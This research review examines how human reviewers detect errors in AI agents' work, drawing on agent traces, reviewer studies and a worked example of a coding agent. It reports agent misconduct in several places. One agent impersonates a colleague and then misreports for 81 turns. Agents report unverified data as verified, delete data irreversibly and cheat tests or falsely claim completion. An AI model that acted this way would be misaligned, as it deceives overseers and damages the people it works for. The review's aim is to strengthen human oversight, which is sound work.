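| Correct results rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

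People caught no more errors with the new display. Their accuracy rose slightly only because they raised two fewer false alarms, which could easily be chance. With the original display, the pooled rates give a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of about 0.6, so people were fairly reluctant to reject a result even though half of the results were wrong. The experts who checked the EduPanel scores were similarly reluctant.

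Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g). The gain in accuracy was small (0.18). People found errors faster (−0.65) and were more confident when they missed one (0.85). With twelve participants, all these estimates are very uncertain. The plausible range for the time saved includes zero, and the range for the added confidence runs from almost nothing to more than twice the estimate.

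The checklist probably contributed to the false confidence because it repeated the agent's own claims. The researchers wrote it by hand but based it on the trace. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, participants saw a green tick next to that requirement, and anyone who trusted the tick had no reason to open the step behind it.

People tended to check the parts that were easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. Some of these misses probably resemble radiologists' search errors, in which the reader never looks at the right place, though it's hard to be sure without eye tracking. Every participant also felt on at least one task that the agent hadn't been thorough enough. One pointed out that they could check individual facts but not whether the agent's search was complete.

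A catch rate of 54% may be higher than these people would manage at work. Many of them used the web to do the task themselves, and several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life. They also knew that judging the results was their only task for the hour.

### Where errors enter a trace

In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It was logged into the company's chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that Alex had not replied. A reviewer who opened this trace near the end would see an agent waiting for a slow colleague, and would have to read back a long way to find out that Alex never received the question.

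Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use this run to introduce a study of where such errors begin. They analysed 95 failed runs, mostly on questions that require searching the web, from six systems of cooperating AI agents. For each run, they identified the earliest fault that led to the failure. Half of these faults entered within the first 18% of the run. The gap between fault and symptom was typically two thirds of the run, partly because they defined the symptom as the step where the wrong final output appeared or the run ended.

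In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence that contradicted the error before the symptom appeared. The agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. In 41 runs, an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. For example, an agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified.

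This is encouraging because it suggests that reviewers could catch most of these errors from the trace without knowing the right answer. But the result doesn't show whether people would notice what the agents ignored. A contradiction that is obvious once someone has pointed out the error may be easy to miss on a first reading. Wang and colleagues also studied only failed runs. If successful runs contain many apparent contradictions too, a reviewer who flags every contradiction will raise many false alarms.

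An AI model, Claude, made the labels, and the researchers had no figure for how often people would agree with it, so the labels need checking. For 88 of the runs, the researchers compared Claude's labels with earlier human labels of the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. Claude's choice was within one step of the human one in 59% of these runs, but in only 45% of the longer ones. Some disagreement is reasonable, because the two sets of labels answer slightly different questions.

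One finding didn't depend on Claude's labels. In 25 of 58 runs in one part of the collection, a content filter crashed the agent that coordinated the others, and the software running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had given. A reviewer who read only that answer couldn't tell that the coordinating agent had crashed.

### Human labels of the first mistake

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in about 2,500 agent runs. The agents were repairing software, working in a computer terminal or analysing biological data. The software and terminal runs averaged about 30 steps, and some runs reached 200. A step counted as a mistake if the agent's decision was wrong given what it knew at the time and led away from any solution.

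Two annotators searched each run independently. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.77 on whether the run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step contained the first one. Careful people can therefore locate a first mistake fairly consistently. Their agreement doesn't measure how many mistakes they caught, because there was no independent answer to score them against and both could overlook the same error. Six AI models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, did much worse when the researchers scored them against the human labels. The strongest found the exact step in only 27% of failed software runs and 32% of failed terminal runs.

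The first mistakes came at widely varying step numbers, so a reviewer couldn't find them by reading only the opening of each trace. The faults that Wang and colleagues found came early, but early faults can still fall at very different step numbers. A fault 18% of the way through comes at step 4 in a short run and step 36 in a run of 200. When agents go wrong also depends on the kind of task. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that agents answering questions often went wrong at the start, while agents that relied heavily on tools tended to fail later by breaking a rule. Most of Wang and colleagues' runs were question answering.

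The end of a trace is a poor place to look for errors. In 84% of the failed software and terminal runs, annotators labelled the last step correct. An agent that has misunderstood a request can write a good file and save it in the right place, and nothing in that last step will show that the file solves the wrong problem.

Mistakes also came in clusters. After a correct step, the next one was wrong 3% of the time in software tasks and 5% in terminal tasks. After a wrong step, these rates rose to 40% and 58%. When a reviewer finds one error, the neighbouring steps are worth reading closely. Earlier steps are worth checking too, since the error may be a consequence of a previous one. The AI judges that Rahman, Kim and colleagues used classified 58% of the mistakes in the first third of a run as new errors rather than consequences, compared with 39% in the last third.

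But in about 43% of the failed runs, the failure built up gradually, with no single turning point. A reviewer asked to find "the" error in such a run has an impossible task. She may instead have to judge that thirty steps, each defensible, are together making no progress.

### Mistakes in successful runs

An agent's result can be right even if its trace contains a mistake. Software agents solved 72% of the tasks in which they made a mistake, mostly because a failing test or an error message led them to fix it. Agents working in a terminal usually got less helpful feedback and solved only 19% of such tasks. In the successful runs that Fan and colleagues collected, between 4% and 14% of the steps were wrong, depending on the type of task.

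A reviewer who rejects every piece of work with a mistake in its trace would therefore reject a lot of good software. For each mistake she finds, she has to check whether the agent later fixed it, which takes more reading.

An agent can also do damage while producing a correct result. In one run that counted as solved, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. A reviewer who tested only the finished program could not have caught this. An audit by Rahman, Kim and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions across all the runs and judged three quarters of them irreversible. The count is approximate because the audit used a keyword search followed by AI judges.

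Reviewers may also disagree about which steps are wrong. Fan and colleagues recruited annotators with a computer science degree and at least a year's experience with language models, and required them to pass a test. In pilot studies, the annotators were less consistent on more complicated tasks. The researchers then gave them the official solutions and the opinions of three AI models, but told them to verify each step themselves. With this help, two annotators gave a step the same label (correct, neutral or wrong) 89% of the time.

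These runs averaged between 3 and 16 steps, far fewer than many coding agents take, yet qualified people who had the official solutions disagreed on how to label one step in nine. Some of the disagreement was probably about whether a harmless but useless step was neutral or wrong. Reviewers at work rarely have an official solution, so their judgments are likely to be less consistent.

### Teachers who saw the error

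A reviewer can recognise an error and still correct only part of it because of who she thinks made it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece, who averaged about 20 years of experience. Each teacher saw one student's answers to an exercise and a mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI system had, then asked each teacher for her own mark.

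The student's mark of 5 was always wrong by three points. For some teachers, four of the student's five answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For others, only one answer was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The teachers had a list showing which answers were correct, so they could easily work out the fair mark.

When the mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were about 1.4 points from the fair one if they thought a colleague had graded the work, and about 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label widened the gap by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the mark was too lenient, the gap was about 1.9 points with a colleague and 1.8 with an AI, but this difference was not statistically significant.

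Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, a summary from one of the researchers' universities, says teachers were less likely to correct a harsh mark from an AI. But the experiment measured how far their marks were from the fair one, not how many of them made a correction. The effect was also small compared with the error that remained in both groups. Even when teachers thought a colleague was responsible, their marks stayed nearly half of the original error away from the fair mark, although the list practically gave them the answer. The number already on the page seems to have influenced them more than the label did.

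The reason the label mattered only for harsh marks is less clear. In *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou suggests that people take strictness as a sign of competence. The paper attributes most of the effect to how able the teachers thought the grader was. But the teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague whether the mark was harsh or lenient, so it is odd that they deferred to it more. They also gave these ratings after choosing their own marks, and may have adjusted the ratings to justify those marks.

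The experiment is good evidence that a label can affect correction, but weak evidence about detection, because the teachers didn't have to find the wrong answers. It also included no correct marks, so it can't show whether the AI label would have made teachers more or less likely to change one.

Experts don't always defer to AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions. The radiologists' average performance didn't improve, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's opinion and their own information as independent. If both are based on the same shadow in an image, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

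A warning may make people more alert. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* describes an experiment in which 198 people did a simple classification task with an AI's help. Of those warned that the AI could be wrong, 93% later said they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of the others. Because these are self-reports, the difference could also reflect a greater willingness to report errors. The two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong did not differ significantly.

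### Whether experience helps

Neither the web-agent studies nor the teacher experiment compared experts' catches and false alarms with novices'. In the teacher experiment, the effect of the AI label did not vary significantly with years of teaching, so long experience gave no clear protection against it. For harsh marks, the effect was clearest among teachers under 51, those with a postgraduate degree, humanities teachers and those who considered themselves good with technology. The differences between some of these groups are uncertain, and the experiment measured how willing teachers were to overrule an AI. Their subject knowledge had little chance to help them because they had a list of the correct answers.

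Experienced programmers seem to use shortcuts when they supervise coding agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites work by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The first shortcut resembles the web-agent participants' trust in a reasonable process. The second is often sensible, since tests allowed many software agents to recover from their mistakes, but it fails when the code and its tests are based on the same misunderstanding of the task.

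Mitchell and colleagues also report that experts rely too much on AI when they work slightly outside their field, for example when an experienced developer has an agent write code in a language she doesn't know. She knows enough to find the code plausible but may not know the pitfalls specific to that language. Their position paper argues for better support for reviewers and doesn't report how often these developers catch errors.

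Agents' errors may also become harder to catch as the agents improve. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), argues that training on human approval removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they don't. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, of which reviewers would catch 60. If training removes 50 of those 60 but only 5 of the other 40, the agent will make 45 errors and reviewers will catch 10. The agent then makes fewer than half as many errors, but the share that reviewers catch falls from 60% to 22%.

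They also expect agents to make mistakes that people wouldn't. In their example, an agent builds a test of whether an AI model is scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own) and names the file "scheming_test.py", so the model can see from the name that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may never have learned to check for it.

Bowkis and colleagues support their claim with argument rather than measurement, and they accept that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. Their argument is strongest for work that only human judgment can assess, such as the conclusions of a research report. When an independent test can show that a program fails, training can remove errors that no reviewer would have noticed.

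## Which expert mechanisms fit agents' output

Even without a direct comparison of experts and novices, we can ask what each expert mechanism needs to work and whether an agent's output provides it.

Suppose a concert hall asks a coding agent to let customers cancel tickets on its website up to 48 hours before a concert. The agent takes 120 steps and hands over a 600-line change, a test report with 212 passes and no failures, and a summary. In the summary, it reports that customers can now cancel online and that all tests pass.

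The work contains three errors. The agent set the deadline to 24 hours in otherwise conventional code. It wrote a test to check that a ticket can't be cancelled 36 hours before a concert. This test would have failed, but the agent saved it in a folder that the testing program doesn't search, so it never ran. At step 90, the agent reset the test database to clear old records. It had read at step 12, in a file of notes for developers, that they must never do this because the box office keeps its seating plans in that database.

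The reset appears only in the trace, because deleting database records doesn't change the program's files. A reviewer could check all 600 lines perfectly and never learn that the seating plans are gone. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) describes an agent's code and its actions as two different things to check, and notes that researchers have mostly studied them separately. We therefore know little about whether developers who review code carefully also examine the agent's actions closely.

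Experienced programmers have spent years reading other people's code, and an agent's code change looks much like it, but few have had comparable practice reading agents' traces. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 13 of whom had programmed for at least seven years. Agents were so new that the researchers asked participants to describe their experience with them roughly rather than in months or years. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and one said they looked only at the plan and the result. People who skip traces don't get better at reading them, and those who read them seldom get the clear feedback that makes intuition trustworthy.

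### Familiar code with an open slot

Chunks work when the material resembles what a person has seen many times. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) finds that most types of bug in AI-written code also occur in code written by people. The main addition is hallucination, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites more mixed results from earlier research. One group found that code from Codex, an early model, shared common mistakes with human code, but another listed ten bug patterns that differed from human ones. On the whole, a reviewer should be able to read the concert hall's change in familiar units, such as "check the deadline", "refund the card" and "release the seat".

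That saves her effort, but it doesn't make the wrong deadline stand out. In a template for checking a deadline, the number of hours is an open slot, and 24 fits it as well as 48. If someone has maintained the hall's website for years and every program she has seen there uses 48, that number may have become part of the template's fixed core, so 24 looks wrong to her. For this error, then, chunking theory predicts that experience with the project matters more than general programming experience.

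The other two errors also look ordinary. The test is well written, and many projects reset a test database before running tests. A reviewer who recognises the reset at once may be less likely to question it.

### What ought to be in the report

A programmer's schema of a finished feature includes a test that ran. If a project had 212 tests and the agent added one, she should expect 213, so a report of 212 passes violates her schema. But the large number of passes will only reassure her unless she knows the earlier total or the report lists the tests by name.

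One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed asked agents to show test results because these were easier to review than code. Another thought that with good enough tests, people would never need to look at the code. Both approaches work only if the important tests ran. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from two AI companies that suggest reviewers can't safely assume this. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These rates are probably much lower on ordinary work, and the concert hall's agent only used the wrong folder, but a test report can look the same whether an agent cheats or makes that kind of mistake.

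Noticing the missing test would also help the reviewer find the wrong deadline, because the test fails when she moves it to the right folder and runs it. A schema could therefore expose two of the errors. It could also expose the database reset, if she has learned to ask who else uses a database before anyone clears it. But she would have to read as far as step 90, and nothing in the change or the summary gives her a reason to.

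### Why a first glance doesn't help

A radiologist's global impression depends on seeing the whole image at once and on abnormalities being visible in peripheral vision. The 600 lines fill about a dozen screens, and the trace fills many more. People also have to look directly at text to read it, and 24 and 48 look alike in peripheral vision. A global impression therefore probably wouldn't reveal any of the three errors.

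Developers do skim, however. One interviewee looked over the name and inputs of every function before submitting code. A few suspected that an agent had gone wrong when it ran unusually long or took an unusual number of turns. A reviewer can also scan the list of changed files, which fits on one screen, and might notice that a change to cancellations had altered the login code. These cues come closest to a first glance, but the interviews don't show how often they were right. In the concert hall example, the file list and run length could both look normal.

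Software might take over part of the job by telling reviewers where to look. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that includes Spotlight, a feature in which an AI model ranks the parts of a change that most need human attention. In a test on 208 changes with a known problem and 90 clean ones, Spotlight flagged 58% of the changes with a problem, compared with 24% for Meta's previous AI reviewer. The paper presents this as a large improvement, but its averages imply that Spotlight also flagged about 38% of the clean changes, against about 5% for the previous reviewer. That gives a d′, a measure of how well a tool tells the two kinds of change apart, of about 0.5 for Spotlight and 0.9 for the previous reviewer. Spotlight caught more problems because it flagged more changes of both kinds, and it was worse at distinguishing between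 them.

It was also poor at locating problems. Its five highest-ranked findings included the right place in only 10% of the changes that had a problem, compared with 3% for the older tool. A reviewer who read only the highlighted parts would miss most of the errors.

### Remembering step 12 at step 90

To catch the reset from memory, the reviewer has to store the note about the database at step 12 and recall it when she reads step 90. This should be easier than remembering that a survey had 412 participants, because "Never reset this database" is a meaningful rule and the command at step 90 involves the same action and database. But the agent may have used that database in thirty other steps, and the rule may be a single line in a long file that the agent opened for another reason. A reviewer who reads the whole trace in order and recognises at step 12 that the rule is important might catch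 the reset through long-term working memory.

Programmers used to build much of this memory by writing the code themselves. One interviewee said their understanding of an agent's code was "very surface level", and that even changing a font size took them quite a while. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a study by Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but reduced their understanding of the code. The people who had used agents largely lost their advantage when they later had to extend the program without one. A reviewer who has delegated the work similarly has fewer memories for step 90 to bring back.

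The way a tool presents the trace can make this harder. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant found the text with linked screenshots especially hard to check when it reversed the order of the steps. The participant explained that if they found an early error, they would know not to rely on anything after it.

Volume may matter more than layout. The case study also cites a practitioner whose weekly commits had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000, which is equivalent to 17 to 33 changes the size of the concert hall's. If each change came with 120 steps, a reviewer would have 2,000 to 4,000 steps to read every week, far too many to study each one for rules that might matter later.

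### Saying what went wrong

Diagnosis begins after the reviewer has noticed a possible problem, so it can't expose an error by itself. She has to know the possible causes and have enough evidence to choose between them. For the deadline, the original request is enough. To explain why the test is missing from the report, she has to know how the testing program finds its files. For the reset, she needs the trace, which shows the command and the note that prohibited it.

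She could also ask the agent, but its explanation may be wrong. One interviewee estimated that their agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time and said it sounded very confident. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking an agent's account of its work against the raw log of its actions.

The diagnosis determines what to do next. Correcting one number fixes the deadline, and moving a file fixes the test, but no code change will restore the seating plans, so someone has to find a backup and warn the box office. A vague request to fix the problem also creates more work, because the agent may alter other parts of the program. Interviewees complained that they had to review all the code again after every such request.

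### Does fluent code help or hide errors?

Code that follows conventions is easier to understand, which should make some errors easier to detect. In Soloway and Ehrlich's study, advanced programmers did much better on conventional programs than on unconventional ones. When names and layout are unsurprising, the reviewer can give more attention to problems such as two people buying the same seat. Agents' descriptions of their changes may help too. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* finds that these descriptions generally match the code, and do so slightly more closely than people's descriptions on its two measures of similarity in meaning.

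But awkward code used to be a useful warning. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) used a statistical model to measure how surprising the code was in ten Java projects. Code with bugs tended to be more surprising, and became less so once programmers fixed it. Inspecting the most surprising lines found bugs about as efficiently as using some well-known bug-finding programs. This is probably because a hurried or confused programmer also writes messy code around the bug. An agent, however, can write a wrong deadline as neatly as a right one. The reviewer then has less evidence that something is wrong, and her d′ falls.

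Neat code may also make her less willing to object. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people mistook a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, for a sign of accuracy.

The link between surprise and bugs is weaker than the 2015 result might suggest, and for some models it reverses. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) compared 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C with versions that three families of AI models wrote from the functions' descriptions. They counted defects with programs that flag suspicious code. After adjustment for length, less predictable human code had slightly more defects, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.06. Code from OpenAI's models showed the same weak tendency. In Python, DeepSeek-Coder (−0.18) and Qwen (−0.14) had more defects in their most predictable code. Much of that code was boilerplate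 that repeated the same faults, such as inputs that a function never uses.

A correlation of 0.06 accounts for less than 1% of the differences in defects, so by this measure a reviewer loses very little when human irregularities disappear. But the measure doesn't capture an error like the wrong deadline, because programs that flag suspicious code don't check it against what the user asked for. The researchers also calculated predictability after replacing names and, apparently, fixed values with placeholders, which would make 24 and 48 identical.

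Software may detect irregularities that people can't see. *Revisiting Unnaturalness for Automated Program Repair* (2024) measured how much more or less predictable a proposed bug fix made the code to a language model. This measure was more accurate than the best existing tools at separating correct fixes from wrong ones that passed the tests.

Fluent code probably makes an error easier to catch when the reviewer can find it by working out what the program does, for example that it refunds a ticket twice. It probably makes an error harder to catch when the code makes sense and is wrong only because of a fact outside it, as with the deadline. An awkward passage might at least have made her slow down and check. In a survey of 21 users of coding agents in *Hedwig* (2026), almost all of them veteran programmers, 13 were concerned about subtle bugs that pass review, more than named any other problem.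 The survey doesn't show how many bugs get past them. To measure the effect of fluency, researchers could plant the same bugs in tidy and untidy versions of a program and compare reviewers' d′, criterion and reading time.

### Patterns that expire

A reviewer might learn the habits of a particular model. One who had worked with DeepSeek-Coder could have learned to look for unused inputs, which made up 31.5% of its defects in C, compared with 7.8% in human code. Improta and colleagues later tested Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, on 600 tasks chosen because older models had done badly on them. Its functions were almost as long as the human ones in Python and Java, and had a similar mix of defects. What the reviewer had learned from DeepSeek-Coder would have been little use here, and could have misled her if she took the absence of unused inputs as a good sign.

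Some weaknesses lasted longer. Security checks flagged 30% of the newer model's answers, compared with 23% of the human ones. The additional flags included weaknesses that had also been common in the older models' code, one of which lets an attacker run commands on the server.

If newer models write code that looks more human, the patterns experienced reviewers learned from human code should fit it better. But chess players can use patterns for decades because the rules stay the same, while a model's habits may change with the next release. The hall's 48-hour rule, its shared database and the way its testing program finds files don't depend on which model writes the code. Reviewers are therefore safer relying on knowledge of the project than on knowledge of a model's quirks, and in this case knowledge of the project would expose all three errors.

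### Layouts that would restore the missing conditions

Several of these mechanisms fail because of how the tool presents the work, and the presentation is easier to change than human memory. The table lists some possible measures. "Inferred" means a measure follows from the mechanisms or from research in other fields, but the evidence here doesn't include a test of it on agents' work.

| Measure | What it gives the reviewer | Error it should expose | Status |
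|---|---|---|---|
| She writes down the requirements before opening the work | Expectations of her own | Deadline | Inferred |
| The tool compares the request with the change | A standard to check against | Deadline | Tested, but not for errors caught |
| The tool orders material by dependency | Both halves of a contradiction in view | Reset | Inferred |
| The tool lists what was not checked | A visible sign of an omission | Missing test | Tested only in combination |
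| The tool links claims to evidence | A quick way to check and diagnose | Depends on the links | Tested only in combination |
| The company plants errors in traces | Practice with feedback | Similar errors in later runs | Inferred |

If the reviewer wrote the requirements first, she would already have "until 48 hours before" in her notes when she saw the number 24. Mitchell and colleagues, drawing on research into other kinds of decision, similarly recommend that people record their own view before they see the agent's. In the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, by contrast, participants saw the checklists together with the agent's answer.

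Meta's system makes the comparison automatically. One AI model infers what the developer wanted, mainly from the conversation with the agent. Another, which doesn't see the agent's summary, describes what the code does. The system then scores the difference, which Meta calls drift, from 0 to 100. For the concert hall, the description should contain "24 hours" and the request "48 hours". The system would not detect the reset, because the comparison covers only the code.

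Maddila and colleagues examined 193 pairs of successive versions of a change. Authors who saw the drift score reduced it by 5.76 points more than authors who didn't. But these authors had chosen which interface to use, and one of the two statistical tests fell short of the usual significance threshold. The scores were also least reliable for partial deviations. The system correctly categorized only 7 of 20 changes with moderate drift, and one wrong number in an otherwise correct feature could well count as moderate.

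Meta also let authors review their own changes with these tools, often without waiting for a colleague. The company attributed no defects to these changes, but developers undid 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. With rates this low, the difference could be due to chance unless there were very many changes.

Ordering by dependency would put the note from step 12 right beside the command at step 90, because the note determines whether the command is safe. A simple version could list everything the agent had read about a database next to each command that alters it, so the reviewer would not have to remember the note. Existing research on order covers files rather than steps. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) cites a study of one large project in which listing the files with the biggest changes first brought problematic files forward better than alphabetical order did. For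 the concert hall, this could make the error harder to find, because a deadline is often set in a small settings file, which would come near the end. Reading the tests first would help more, because the reviewer would already know that the program must refuse a cancellation at 36 hours when she saw the 24.

Another agent could also search the trace for contradictions. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), one developer said "agents and humans catch different types of errors". Notes and other materials saved during the work also helped some developers recover the context later. But the AI judges that Rahman, Kim and colleagues tested often failed to find the exact step where the first mistake occurred, so a trace could still contain errors even if the agent's search found none.

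A list of what was not checked would make the missing test visible, for example as "1 test added, 0 run". Software can produce this list by comparing the tests in the change with the log of tests that ran. The list shouldn't come from the agent, which may not detect its own omissions. In the second web-agent study, one participant ranked the checklist first because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other displays made the results look more certain than they were. The third study marked such gaps with a yellow question mark, but tested the mark only in combination with the other new features. People caught no more errors with the new display, so it is unclear whether the marks alone helped.

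The same display included links to evidence, which are more useful when they start from the requirements than from the agent's claims. A link from "all tests pass" leads to a log with 212 passes, which is accurate but doesn't show what was left untested. If the links start from the requirements, the reviewer can see that the 48-hour deadline has no completed test.

Planted errors could give reviewers the practice with traces that they lack, which none of these layouts does. Mitchell and colleagues suggest them mainly for detecting when a reviewer's judgment is getting worse, but telling her afterwards what she missed would also help her learn. A company could insert a forbidden command into a copy of an old trace, so that no real database is at risk. It would need to add new kinds of error as models change, or its reviewers would only get practice at spotting the errors of older agents.
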